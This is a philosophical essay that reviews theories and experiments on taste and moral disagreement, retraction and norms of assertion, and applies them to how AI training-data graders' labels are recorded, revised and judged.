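Suppose one cook says "I really like cow's tongue" and the other answers "Well, I don't like it!" Both statements can be true, but the cooks still seem to be in conflict. *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste* (Buekens, 2009) explains taste disputes as conflicts of this kind, between attitudes. Someone who calls a roller coaster fun asserts that it is fun by her standards and also shows how she feels about it. A second speaker who says it isn't fun reveals an opposing feeling. Buekens concludes that there are no faultless disagreements in Kölbel's sense, only clashing attitudes accompanied by compatible assertions. Because the sentence still has ordinary true-or-false content,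 his account avoids pure expressivism's difficulty with evaluative words in "if" clauses.

Buekens has in mind people who argue openly, and he finds it odd to say that people who hide their feelings are actively disagreeing. Wyatt, in *How to Canberra-plan disagreement*, distinguishes being in disagreement from the activity of disagreeing. If Henry believes the earth is 6,000 years old and Stephen believes it is 4.5 billion, they are in disagreement even if they have never discussed it. Ana and Ben are likewise in disagreement as soon as both have graded the reply, even if the team never brings them together.

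It is harder to say what makes two attitudes conflict rather than merely differ. Two desires clearly conflict if they can't both be satisfied. As Marques points out, this doesn't explain disputes about taste, since one cook can eat the tongue while the other leaves it. Wyatt proposes, roughly, that two people's preferences conflict if no one person could hold both kinds at once, such as preferring to taste something and preferring not to. Marques suggests that because people evolved to coordinate with one another, they see conflict in differing preferences even when nothing needs coordinating.

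A team building a model does have something to coordinate. If the model gives the same advice to every user in the daughter's position, it either sends this reply or doesn't, and Ana and Ben can't both get what they want. The team could reduce this conflict by letting users choose between versions. But Ana might still object if she cares about how all fathers are treated, including the fathers of users who choose Ben's version.

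### Arguing over a word

Philosophers have often argued that people who genuinely disagree when they use an evaluative word must mean the same thing by it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject this inference. In what they call metalinguistic negotiation, two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how to use it. On this account, Ana's label is true given what she means by "respectful", and Ben's is true given what he means, but each is also trying to get the team to adopt their usage. The choice of usage matters to them because the team trains the model to give replies that graders label "respectful".

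Ana might object that she is talking about the father and has no interest in words. Plunkett and Sundell reply that these negotiations are often tacit, so even the speakers may not realise they are disputing which concept to use. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test against what graders say about themselves.

Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but thinks the metalinguistic account gets the order of justification backwards. On that account, as he describes it, speakers negotiate the best use of a word based on the social role it already has. Ana, by contrast, seems to want "respectful" to cover a father's claim on his daughter because she thinks the claim matters, and she would still think so if the team dropped the word from its guidelines. Marques similarly argues that people fight over usage because their attitudes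 conflict. If she is right, winning the argument about the word won't end the conflict. In a labelling project, whoever maintains the guidelines can at least settle the usage.

### What ordinary speakers think

Philosophers mostly rely on their own intuitions about whether taste disputes are faultless. In *Arguing with experts*, Kaiser and Rudin (2021) surveyed 84 native speakers of American English. Each participant read 16 short dialogues about a wine, a beer, a painting or a film, mixed in with 24 unrelated ones. In each of the 16, one person called the item something like tasty, revolting or boring, and the other replied that it was not. In some dialogues both people were experts, and in others an expert contradicted a non-expert. Participants rated each dialogue from 1 (one of the two people is wrong) to 6 (both can be right). Afterwards they said, for each of the four subjects, whether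 experts' opinions are more valid than other people's.

For every subject, most participants said that everyone's opinion is equally valid. They rated the disputes about wine and art as more faultless than participants who favoured experts did, with regression estimates of about 1.0 for wine and 1.6 for art. The trend was the same for beer and films but wasn't statistically significant. Participants who favoured wine experts also rated disputes between an expert and an amateur as about half a point less faultless than disputes between two experts. In an earlier study, Kaiser and Rudin found that people consider disputes about divisive foods such as blue cheese more faultless than disputes about widely liked ones such as chocolate. They conclude that the impression of faultlessness can't come from the meaning of words like "tasty" alone.

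These results show that the impression varies with the speakers and with the person judging them, but they don't favour any one of the philosophical accounts over the others. Kaiser and Rudin didn't ask whether the two speakers disagreed, so a participant who answered that both could be right may have heard either a real contradiction or two people reporting their own tastes. The question about experts also came last, so some participants may have chosen an answer that fitted the ratings they had already given.

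The results may not carry over to respect, either. Wright thinks that faultless disagreement is firmly part of how people ordinarily think about taste, but he cites work by the psychologists Goodwin and Darley as evidence of a strong underlying tendency to treat morality as objective. John Eriksson holds that moral disagreements, unlike disagreements about taste, intuitively involve a fault, and he attributes this to people's readiness to challenge moral judgments that conflict with their own. Pietroiusti (2021) argues that Eriksson hasn't given enough reason to think that moral and taste judgments differ in this readiness.

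An adjudicator between graders is in much the same position as Kaiser and Rudin's participants. If the food result carries over, an adjudicator will be quicker to fault a lone grader who disagrees with nine others than one of four who disagree with six, even if the lone grader has carefully applied an unusual standard. Trust in experts could also distort the decision. A sensible precaution is to have the adjudicator read the graders' reasons before learning who chose each label or how many did.

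### What graders' comments can show

A pair of opposite labels doesn't show what the graders disagree about, so the team should ask for a short comment with each label. Suppose that, under the guidelines, a reply is disrespectful if it dismisses a relative's feelings. Ana writes, "It brushes aside how her father will feel." Ben writes, "No, the second sentence warns her that he'll be hurt." They are using the same criterion and disagree about whether the reply meets it. A third person can reread the second sentence and may be able to show that one of them is wrong by that criterion. The dataset should then contain the original labels, the passage each grader relied on, the version of the guidelines, and the corrected label with the reason for it.

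Now suppose Ana writes, "It does acknowledge his feelings, but respecting a parent takes more than that." Ben answers, "That's about duty. 'Respectful' should only cover how the reply speaks about him." They agree about what the reply says, so rereading it won't help. A majority vote would pick a definition without anyone having to defend it. The team should take the disagreement to whoever maintains the guidelines, who could choose one definition or split the grading question into two, one about manner and one about duty. The dataset should include both proposed definitions, the decision and who made it, and the labels from before and after. Neither original label should count as an error, because the guidelines had not yet defined "respectful".

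Graders may still disagree after the team settles what "respectful" means. If the team adopts Ben's definition, Ana may enter "respectful" as instructed and add, "But the model still shouldn't tell her this." The team can look for such cases by asking both graders whether the model should give this advice to this user, and why, without using the disputed word. Suppose Ana and Ben answer for the 30 contested replies and agree on 12. Their dispute about those 12 was probably over the word, although they may have agreed for unrelated reasons, such as both thinking that honesty mattered more than respect. On the other 18, they disagree about how the model should treat people, and a better definition of "respectful" won't change that. The team should store each grader's answer and reason next to the label for these 18, so that anyone who uses the labels later can see that the graders understood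 the word in the same way but disagreed about what the model should do.

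## What people say about judgments they no longer share

A year after she graded the reply "not respectful", Ana holds Ben's standard and disagrees with her own earlier grade. Suppose the team asks her about that grade. She might call it false, say it was right by the standard she held then, or enter a new grade without judging the old one. Theories of evaluative claims predict different responses, and researchers have tested these predictions on ordinary speakers, mostly with stories about food and about where someone might be.

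### MacFarlane's two rules

MacFarlane connects relative truth to what people do through two rules for assertion:

- **Reflexive truth rule.** You may assert a proposition in context C1 only if it is true as used in C1 and assessed from C1.
- **Retraction rule.** In context C2, you must take back an assertion you made in C1 if the proposition is not true as used in C1 and assessed from C2.

Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, quotes the first rule with the same context in both places. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, prints C2 as the rule's context of assessment, but this must be a slip, because he then says that the two contexts coincide.

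Only the second rule separates assessment relativism from nonindexical contextualism. The first rule can't distinguish them because the two contexts are the same when someone makes a claim, and MacFarlane concedes that this rule gives contexts of assessment no essential role. A year after Ana entered her label, the two contexts differ. "Not respectful" is not true by her present standard, so the retraction rule requires her to take it back. Under nonindexical contextualism, a change of standard can never oblige her to withdraw it.

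Retracting a claim, in MacFarlane's sense, means cancelling the commitments that came with making it. Ana can retract her label without admitting fault, since she may have graded exactly as she should have. The obligation to retract applies when someone challenges her, as the team does by showing her the old label. Marques, following Laura Caponetto, adds that only the person who made a claim can retract it. Ben can deny Ana's label, and a developer can delete it from the file, but neither can retract it for her.

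Kneer argues that a survey can show whether such a rule exists, because a rule of ordinary speech, unlike a law, doesn't exist if no one follows it. MacFarlane accepts the general point. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, quote him as saying that it is an empirical question whether a relativist theory best fits any of our talk.

### Fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon

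MacFarlane called fish sticks tasty as a child, and he says he would take that back if someone reminded him of it now. Kneer turned this example into a story about John, who at age five tells his sister Sally that fish sticks are delicious. Twenty years later she asks whether he still likes them, and he says he doesn't. Some participants read that Sally called his old remark false, and others read that she told him he was required to take it back. Both groups rated their agreement with her from 1 to 7. In a second story, John had said that building sandcastles was great fun.

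The 164 participants whose answers Kneer kept mostly disagreed with Sally. In the fish sticks case, their mean agreement was 2.24 that John's remark was false and 2.77 that he had to take it back. In the sandcastle case, the means were 2.21 and 2.34.

People may not expect a grown man to answer for something he said when he was five, so Kneer ran a second experiment in which a man praises salmon at his birthday dinner but no longer likes it a few weeks later. The results were almost the same, at 2.41 for "false" and 2.51 for "required to take back".

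Low ratings might also mean that participants disliked Sally's bluntness or misunderstood the question. In his third experiment, with 297 participants, Kneer added two cases on which contextualists and relativists agree. In one, the speaker liked the thing and still does, so the old claim is true on either view. In the other, the speaker praised something he disliked then and still dislikes, so the claim is false on either view. The table gives mean agreement across all three stories.

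| The speaker's taste | "It was false" | "Required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then, dislikes it now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Disliked it then and now | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The ratings for "false" are the strongest evidence here against relativism. Participants were willing to call a taste claim false when the speaker had never liked the food, but a later change of taste made almost no difference to their ratings.

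The last row also helps with a question that the first two experiments left open, namely whose taste the participants were using. On assessment relativism in its simple form, a participant who loves fish sticks should judge John's remark by her own taste and call it true, whatever John thinks of them. If participants had done that, many would have refused to call the remark false even when John had always hated fish sticks. They seem instead to have gone by John's taste, and by his taste at the time he spoke. (Some may have heard "false" as "insincere", since a boy who praises food he hates isn't being honest, so 5.96 may be somewhat too high.)

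The ratings for taking the remark back are harder to interpret. Participants were neutral about whether a speaker must withdraw even a claim that was never true. Kneer concludes that assertion has no retraction rule. But people might also resist the word "required" because it seems too strong for a remark about fish sticks, whatever they think about truth. The comparison between rows still counts against MacFarlane. His rule treats a claim that has become false for the speaker the same as one that was always false, but participants rated them more than two points apart.

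### The bubblegum experiments

Dinges and Zakkou distrust questions about what a speaker is required or permitted to say, because participants may think of manners or morals instead of the rules of language. They therefore asked people to predict what they themselves would say. Their first experiment randomly assigned 289 participants to one of two stories. In one, participants imagined trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it, and telling a friend that it isn't tasty. A few weeks later they have come to like it, and the friend reminds them of what they said. In the other story, they liked Yumble at first and later came to dislike it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two replies. In the first story, one reply called the old remark false and added that Yumble is tasty. The other called the remark true but added, "Still, Yumble is tasty."

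When a taste changed from dislike to liking, the "false" reply scored 54.28 on average and the "true" reply 38.10. When it changed from liking to dislike, "true" scored 47.01 and "false" 42.87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dinges and Zakkou describe the overall result as an even split, and they call the influence of which way the taste changed a "direction effect".

Most participants had a clear preference. The typical gap between one person's two ratings was 55 to 58 points. The averages were near the middle because these preferences roughly cancelled out.

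Dinges and Zakkou tested two alternative explanations. People might avoid sentences with "not", which would have produced the direction effect. A second experiment therefore replaced "is tasty" and "isn't tasty" with "tastes good" and "tastes bad". The effect remained, at 48.96 for "false" against 33.78 for "true" when dislike turned to liking. People might also have answered at random. In a third experiment, the original remark was "I find Yumble tasty" or "I don't find Yumble tasty", which almost everyone agrees is a report about the speaker. Participants now clearly preferred the "true" reply, as they should have if they understood the task.

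In a later paper, Kneer blames the even split on the wording of the "true" reply. "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds close to a contradiction, and it mentions only the speaker's present taste, which contextualists consider irrelevant to the old claim. Dinges and Zakkou had seen this objection coming. They answered that a contextualist should still expect people to prefer a clumsy truth to an outright falsehood. Kneer doubts that people will choose a reply that sounds confused, and he reran the experiment three times with the replies reworded:

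- He changed the second half of the "true" reply to "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty" and left the "false" reply alone. "True" now scored above 80 and "false" below 25.
- He kept those replies but made participants choose one of them or neither. More than three quarters chose "true", and fewer than one in ten chose "false".
- He had both replies mention the speaker's taste then and now. "True" scored above 75, and "false" was again well below the midpoint.

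In the first rerun, support for the "false" reply fell by more than half, although its wording hadn't changed. This suggests people had chosen it in the original experiment partly because the alternative was awkward.

The new wording may still have led people to the contextualist reading, since all three "true" replies mention what the speaker found tasty or what was tasty *to* him. Dinges and Zakkou's control experiment shows how much such phrases matter, since participants strongly favoured "true" once the original remark was about what the speaker finds tasty. The reruns show that people readily accept a contextualist defence of an old claim when it is offered to them, but not that they would come up with it themselves. The fish-stick experiments are better evidence on that point, because Sally's verdict that the remark was false came with no explanation, and participants still rejected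 it.

Kneer also dismisses the direction effect as small and unreliable. It was absent from his first rerun, and he writes that it was reversed in the forced choice. But the pattern he describes there matches the original, with "true" more popular when liking turned to dislike. In the third rerun, too, the preference for "true" was weaker when dislike turned to liking. The effect may therefore be real, though slight. If it extends to grades, someone like Ana, who has moved from disapproval to approval, would be slightly more willing to call her old grade false than someone who has moved the other way.

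### When taking it back is appropriate but not required

Some experiments do find that people favour retraction. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin published the best-known one in 2014. In their scenario, Sally doesn't know where Joe is and says that he might be in Boston. George then learns from an email that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants tended to deny that Sally's remark was false, but agreed it would be appropriate for her to take it back.

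Knobe and Yalcin asked whether it was appropriate for a speaker to retract a claim, whereas MacFarlane's rule concerns when a speaker must. Apologising for arriving two minutes late, for example, can be appropriate without being required. Marques and Kneer each repeated the study with "required" instead of "appropriate". Marques first asked Americans whether the claim was false and whether the speaker was required to retract it. She then asked Spanish speakers all three questions, using the claim that José might be in Barcelona. The table gives mean agreement, again from 1 to 7, with statements about the claim containing "might".

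| Experiment | It was false | Appropriate to take back | Required to take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin, United States | about 3 | about 5.5 | not asked |
| Kneer, United States | not asked | 5.75 | 3.41 |
| Marques, United States | 3.49 | not asked | 3.26 |
| Marques, Spain | 2.17 | 4.43 | 2.91 |

Ratings for "required" were below the midpoint in every experiment that included it, and close to "false" in both of Marques's studies. Ratings for "appropriate" were much higher wherever it was included, though the Spanish participants were lukewarm even about that.

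Marques's Spanish study also casts doubt on Kneer's broader conclusion that assertion has no retraction rule. When Sara said flatly that José *was* in Barcelona, participants agreed that this was false (6.19) and that she was obliged to take it back (5.42). These answers fit the philosopher Michael Dummett's principle that a speaker must withdraw an assertion that proves incorrect. Americans were noticeably less willing to demand a retraction in the same situation, and Marques doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the Spanish question made the obligation sound lighter by giving an example of how little a retraction takes, something like "OK, forget about that".

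Knobe and Yalcin suggest that people might withdraw a remark they don't think was false to undo its effect on the conversation. Sally had put Boston on the list of places worth considering, and she would be taking it off. A speaker may also want to cancel something she implied. In Marques's example, someone tells a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner, then realises that he will assume it is open. She may take the remark back even though the station exists.

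Marques uses such cases to point out that withdrawing a claim doesn't prove that it was false. Dummett's principle says only that speakers must withdraw claims that were false. Saying "I guess I was wrong" doesn't prove that the claim was false either. Marques imagines a girl, Lia, who at twelve describes herself as very mature. At sixteen, Lia could naturally say either that she had been wrong or that she had been mature for a twelve-year-old.

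If Ana asks the team to replace "not respectful" with "respectful" in a dataset, she may mean that her old grade was wrong when she made it, or only that nobody should train a model on it any more. A file that keeps only the new label doesn't record which she meant.

An experiment by Almagro and colleagues (2023) suggests that it also matters whether a judgment was made in public. In Kneer and Marsili's summary, someone calls a basketball player lousy, and the player later wins the NBA's award for young players. Participants agreed somewhat that the speaker needed to retract if he had said this in public, and agreed less if he had said it in private. Kneer and Marsili reply that "lousy" isn't a word of personal taste, and that participants may have thought it unfair to run down a good player in public. Both points are reasonable, but they make the experiment more relevant to grading, because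 "respectful" isn't a word of personal taste either, and a published label can affect people who never met the grader. The experiment is less useful here in one respect, because the award is new evidence about the player and the speaker may not have changed his standard for what makes a player good.

### Different readers behind one average

Most of these studies compare group averages, which can conceal disagreement among participants. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 7, the mean is 4, although nobody is neutral. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell, in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, reanalysed Knobe and Yalcin's data to check for such disagreement. Nearly all participants agreed that Sally had said something false when she had said that Joe was in Boston, but their answers varied widely when she had said only that he might be there, with some agreeing and others disagreeing.

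They then tested whether different people consistently read "might" in different ways. In one of the experiment's twelve stories, Jed sees the outline of a man approaching a coffee shop and says at 14:10 that it might be Fred. Two minutes later, a security guard with a better view notices that the man lacks Fred's scar. Participants said whether Jed's remark was justified, whether it was true at 14:10, whether it was true now, and whether it and the guard's statement could both be true.

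Next, participants read the answers of three fictional people who had judged one of the stories differently:

| View | Was the remark true when Jed made it? | Is it true after the guard's discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | Yes | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes | No |
| Objectivism | No | No |

According to objectivism about "might", whether the remark was true depends on what someone who knew all the facts would judge. Jed's remark was therefore false, because the man was never Fred, though Jed was fully justified in making it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell had participants read how the three fictional people criticised one another and then take a side. Each side implied a particular interpretation of "might", so the researchers used these choices to sort 540 participants into contextualists, relativists and objectivists.

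Some participants shifted their verdicts as relativism predicts, calling a remark true when the speaker made it and no longer true after new information came in. This is reported as some of the first evidence of such shifts. Participants could tell truth from justification, so the shift wasn't simply a confusion of the two. Their judgments about whether two people disagreed also matched their judgments about truth.

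A week later, a second session tested whether participants followed the retraction rule. The prediction was that those classed as relativists or objectivists would apply it and contextualists would not. The results were less favourable to relativism than the first session's. In a further experiment, participants on average had no strong preference about whether a speaker should retract a "might" claim. The exception was a group of objectivists with training in logic, who applied the rule. So even where some people's verdicts about truth shift as MacFarlane predicts, he can't assume that speakers share a duty to retract.

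Dinges and Zakkou explain the even split in the bubblegum results by giving taste claims two readings, but participants might also differ in which reading they habitually adopt. Their experiment can't distinguish a person who always gives taste claims a relativist reading from one who happened to do so that day. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell's method could make this distinction if someone applied it to evaluative words.

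### How relativists can reply

MacFarlane argues that speakers who stand by their old claims may have meant something whose truth doesn't vary with the assessor. If Sally replies that she never said Joe *was* in Boston, for example, she may have meant a claim tied to what she knew at the time. Marques objects that ordinary speakers would then have to intend either an assessment-relative claim or a fixed one, a distinction most people have never heard of.

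Under flexible relativism, which Dan Zeman also discusses, participants can judge John's remark by the taste he had at five. This fits the fish-stick results, but Kneer and Marsili worry, as Beddor and Egan themselves did, that such a view may fit any result. They also think MacFarlane's favourite examples should work without such additions. If the question under discussion selects the perspective, as Beddor and Egan propose, people's verdicts should at least change with the question.

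Marques doubts that the existing experiments can show this. Participants who read that a remark was "true" may take it to mean true given everything in the story, or true given what the speaker believed. If a new question changes their verdict, it may have changed only what they understood by "true". She admits that the same ambiguity could affect her own questions about falsity.

Wyatt and Ulatowski read Kneer's data as compatible with MacFarlane's semantics. One way to reconcile the two is to separate the semantics from the retraction rule. Under the semantics, a claim has a truth value only relative to an assessor's standard. The rule requires speakers to withdraw claims that have become false for them. If people reject the rule, one can drop it and keep the semantics.

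This defence gives up the retraction rule, which MacFarlane introduced to show what difference contexts of assessment make in practice. Without it, a relativist needs some other behaviour that nonindexical contextualism can't explain equally well. The defence also does little to explain the ratings for "false", which don't depend on any view about retraction. A relativist could try to explain them by saying participants adopted John's earlier perspective, but that brings back the problem of testing the flexible view.

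### From taste and "might" to moral and political grades

None of these experiments asked people to look back on a moral or political judgment of their own. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), Khoo and Knobe tested intuitions about correctness in moral disputes between two people, which differ from one person's change of mind. The results on taste and "might" therefore apply only tentatively to moral and political judgments that people no longer share.

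John's verdict on fish sticks follows closely from whether he enjoys them. As Kneer points out, "The salad is delicious but I don't like it" sounds odd, whereas "The reply is respectful but I don't like it" sounds natural. Ana gave a reason for her grade, which was that the advice treated the father's claim on his daughter too lightly. If she comes to think that was a bad reason, "I was wrong" is more natural for her to say than for John, who merely stopped enjoying a food. The tendency to treat morality as objective, for which Wright cites Goodwin and Darley, also suggests this difference.

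In the "might" experiments, someone becomes better informed, and people still mostly refuse to call the old claim false. This doesn't show that Ana would refuse to call her old grade false if she believed that her moral understanding had improved. Sally said only that Joe might be in Boston, which was sensible given what she knew. Ana's "not respectful" had no hedge. In that way it is more like the flat statement that Joe is in Boston, which participants readily called false once they knew where he was.

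Whether a grader calls her old grade false therefore depends largely on how she understands her own change, and two graders can describe the same change differently. Suppose a grader, Dina, once marked a reply about rent control as politically biased because it gave most of its space to economists who oppose the policy. She now thinks that a reply can give more space to the better-supported side without being biased. If she sees this as a change in what she asks of a fair reply, the taste experiments are the better guide, and she will probably say that her old grade was right by her old standard. If she believes she has discovered what fairness always required, she is more likely to call the old grade false. If she had simply misread the reply and it gave both sides equal space, we could call the old grade a mistake without a theory of evaluative claims.

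### Keeping the old grade

The evidence from taste and "might" suggests that most graders would not call an old grade false merely because their standard has changed. This favours a grader-indexed record. The team should keep Ana's "not respectful" label, with its date and a note of the standard she used, and add "respectful" as a separate, dated label. If the team overwrote the first label, later users of the file would probably assume Ana had corrected a mistake.

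The team should also ask the grader whether her old grade was incorrect when she entered it and whether the team should stop using it, and store both answers. The gap between "appropriate" and "false" suggests that people who want a label out of use often don't think it was false. Suppose all ten graders revise some of their grades. Eight say the old grades were right by the standard they held then, and two say theirs were wrong all along. The eight graders' old grades are a dated record of a standard that other people may still hold. The file should state that the other two no longer regard their old grades as correct even for that time, without extending this to the eight.

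## When a grade or a value claim is warranted

Ana's file now holds two labels for the same reply, "not respectful" from last year and "respectful" from today. The team keeps a reliability score for each grader and has to decide whether the first label should lower Ana's. It should if a grader does something wrong whenever she enters a label that later proves incorrect. Philosophers have long argued about the more general question of whether someone may properly assert something false.

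### Four rules for making a claim

Kneer and Marsili sort the main answers into four rules. The rules differ on careful mistakes, in which a speaker believes something false on good evidence, and on lucky guesses, in which she believes something true on a hunch.

| Rule | You may assert something only if | Careful mistake | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | you know it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
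| Truth | it is true | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Justification | you rationally believe it | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Belief | you believe it | Allowed | Allowed |

The knowledge rule, the truth rule and MacFarlane's reflexive truth rule are all factive, meaning they permit only true claims. The belief rule only requires speakers not to lie. Kneer argues that if people may assert falsehoods they have good reason to believe, it is unclear why claims about taste or value should follow MacFarlane's rule or the retraction rule that goes with it.

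In *The test of truth*, Turri asked people about Maria, who collects watches. Her inventory lists a 1990 Rolex Submariner, so she believes she owns one, but the inventory is wrong. A guest asks whether she has that model. Participants overwhelmingly answered that she should not say yes, as the factive rules predict. Turri's *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* also reports that the knowledge rule had passed a direct test.

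Turri found further support in animal behavior. Some sparrows and wasps carry markings that signal dominance, and others of their species attack individuals whose markings are misleading. Kneer and Marsili answer that this would support the truth rule at most, because the animals punish false signals but not true ones sent without knowledge. Human rules may also differ from those of sparrows and wasps.

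Critics then found two problems with the watch story. Maria knows that her inventory contains some mistakes, which weakens her evidence, and the word "should" is ambiguous. In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) repeated the experiment and asked participants what they had meant. Most had meant that saying yes would not serve Maria's interests, rather than that it would break a rule. When they changed the story and questions to focus on whether she would break a rule, participants overwhelmingly allowed the careful mistake.

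Kneer (2021) recruited 1,091 people for the two experiments in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*. In the first, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Asked whether Bob should say that she drives an American car, 80 percent of Americans, 75 percent of Germans and 83 percent of Japanese participants said yes. In the second, Carlos tells a traveller that her flight leaves from gate 24. At least 96 percent in each country approved of his claim when he had read this on the departure list, but between 2 and 12 percent did when he had only a hunch. The question about Bob also used "should", so that word can't fully explain Turri's result, and Maria's unreliable inventory probably contributed.

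*Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri's reply to Kneer's earlier work, reports that one series of studies contained a confound and that participants again tied assertion to truth in new experiments without it. The reply came before the experiments in three countries, so it doesn't address them.

Other defenders of the knowledge rule, including Timothy Williamson, appeal to excuses. If you promise to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down on the way, you break your promise, but nobody blames you. On their view, Maria also breaks the rule blamelessly, and people may call her claim permissible only because they excuse her. Kneer and Marsili think the data count against this. Turri and Peter Blouw found that when someone blamelessly breaks a rule, about half of people deny that she broke it, but far more than half approve of claims that are careful but mistaken. Marsili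 and Wiegmann also let participants answer that the speaker had broken the rule inadvertently, and almost nobody chose that answer.

Kneer and Marsili suggest that truth determines whether an assertion succeeds, not whether it was permissible. A false assertion would then be like a penalty kick that misses the goal, which fails without breaking any rule. This would explain why people find it appropriate, but not obligatory, for a speaker to take back a claim that turned out to be false. Turri himself once proposed that an assertion needs knowledge to be good but only reasonable belief to be permissible, though he later returned to the stricter rule that permissible assertion requires knowledge.

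For everyday factual claims, the justification rule currently has the better evidence. But these experiments are about watches, cars and departure gates, and people may judge moral claims by a different rule.

### Correct labels and warranted labels

The distinction between success and permissibility suggests that a dataset should record separately whether each label is correct and whether it was warranted. A label is warranted if the grader made it properly given her evidence and instructions, whether or not it proves correct. Ana graded carefully under guidelines that left "respectful" to her own judgment, so her "no" was warranted, and her later change of mind can't alter that. Only its correctness depends on which view of evaluative claims is right.

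The team can treat Ana fairly without settling the dispute about assertion. The justification rule allows her label. MacFarlane's rule does too, because the label was true by the standard she held when she entered it. She broke a rule only if assertion requires truth and the reply was respectful all along, as an objectivist might hold. Even then, defenders of the knowledge rule would excuse her.

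A team that records only whether each label is correct can rank a careless grader above a careful one. Suppose the team adopts Ben's standard and replaces Ana's labels on the 30 contested replies. If it measures reliability by matches with the new labels, Ana's first round of grading scores 70 percent, even though she applied her own standard without error. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 replies are respectful by Ben's standard. Someone who clicked "respectful" every time without reading anything would score 80 percent, though none of those labels was warranted.

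To check whether labels are warranted, the team could ask graders to explain a sample of them. A grader would have to point to the passage and the guideline behind her label. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* describes a similar proposal by Mikkel Gerken that scientists who discuss ongoing research with colleagues should have a justification they can explain to anyone who asks.

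Ana would not have to agree with the guideline. Jennifer Lackey argues that people can properly assert something they don't believe if it is reasonable to believe it and they assert it for that reason. That would cover Ana when she follows guidelines that impose Ben's standard. But if everyone understands her label as "respectful by these guidelines", she does believe what she is asserting.

### Grading for other people

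If someone says that the crème caramel is delicious, listeners assume she has tasted it. Ninan calls this an acquaintance inference. Listeners don't make the same assumption if she says that it contains cardamom, since she could have read the recipe. Saying that the dessert is not delicious also implies that she has tasted it, but saying that it *must have been* delicious does not.

One explanation relies on the knowledge rule, which says that you may assert only what you know. You normally can't know whether a food is delicious without tasting it. (A defender of the justification rule could say the same about having good reasons.) Ninan objects that this explains too little. Suppose a guest has mixed up two desserts and says that either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious. She implies that she has tasted at least one of them. The explanation doesn't account for this, because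 it covers only what it takes to know that a particular dessert is delicious, and she doesn't know that about either. Ninan's expressivist account instead explains the implication by the liking that a speaker expresses, since nobody can like the taste of something they have never tasted.

Someone who says "Nothing on the dessert table is delicious" implies that they have tried everything on it. A grader who reports that nothing in a batch of 100 replies is offensive implies that she has read all 100. If she read only ten, she should say so. The implication may be weaker for "offensive" than for "delicious", because people call a speech offensive after hearing a reliable report of it. A team that wants a grader's own judgment should still require her to read the text.

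People also use taste words on someone else's behalf. A friend who is asked how Sue's holiday in Sardinia is going might say that the seafood is delicious. This implies that Sue has tasted it, not that the friend has. Ninan calls this use exocentric and the ordinary use, in which speakers go by their own taste, autocentric.

Graders need to know whether the team wants their own verdict or a prediction of other people's reactions. Suppose a model's reply describes deafness as a tragedy, and the team asks Erik, who can hear, to grade it. "This is offensive" can be Erik's own verdict. For that verdict to be warranted, he has to have read the reply and applied his standard, but he doesn't have to be deaf, just as Ana doesn't have to be the father in her example. "Deaf people would find this offensive" is a prediction, and Erik's own reaction is weak evidence for it. He needs to know something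 about how deaf people react, such as what deaf readers said about similar replies. He could be right about one claim and wrong about the other, for instance if he sees nothing offensive in wording that most deaf readers resent.

A prediction of how people judge a reply can have a fixed label even if a verdict on the reply can't. Suppose the team asks whether most deaf users of its product find the reply offensive, and 130 of the 200 deaf users do. The answer is yes for every assessor, including one who thinks the 130 are mistaken. If the team asks Erik only whether the reply is "offensive to deaf people", it won't know whether he gave his own verdict or predicted the deaf users' verdict.

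It is safest to treat an automated judge's label as a prediction too. The team can leave open the disputed question of whether a model can have anything like a reaction of its own, because it validates the judge against human labels. If the judge matched deaf readers on 90 of 100 earlier replies, the team has good reason to expect a match on similar ones. A match doesn't show that the judge followed the written criteria. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a judge can agree with a human even where the rubric doesn't determine the winner. To conclude that a reply *is* offensive, the team needs a further premise, for instance that a reply is offensive if most of the people it describes find it so. This premise is a value claim, and validating the judge provides no evidence for it.

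### Three ways to answer a contested question

Warrant also matters when a model makes a value claim. Suppose a user asks whether euthanasia is wrong, and the model replies only, "Euthanasia is wrong." The team can't label that answer correct without endorsing the claim. Under the justification rule, the answer is warranted if good reasons support it, but a bare assertion gives a grader no reasons to check.

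The model could instead say that euthanasia is wrong on the view that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life. People who reject that view can still grade this answer as correct, because they only have to check whether the conclusion follows from the view. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a task of this kind, in which a model is given a moral question *q* and a theory *T* and must produce a judgment *j* and a justification that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. They contrast it with predicting P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgments that a population π would give. A model may do well at either task and badly at the other.

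A user who wants to know whether euthanasia is wrong gets no answer from either task. The choice of theory can also mislead the user. If a model's output included only views that condemn euthanasia, every sentence could be accurate and the user could still conclude that no serious view permits it.

A third kind of answer contains the main considerations, a conclusion with reasons, and an acknowledgment that informed people disagree. A grader can check whether the facts are right, whether the reasons support the conclusion, and whether the answer includes the strongest opposing considerations. Two answers with opposite conclusions can then both get full marks, so the team doesn't need a gold answer about euthanasia.

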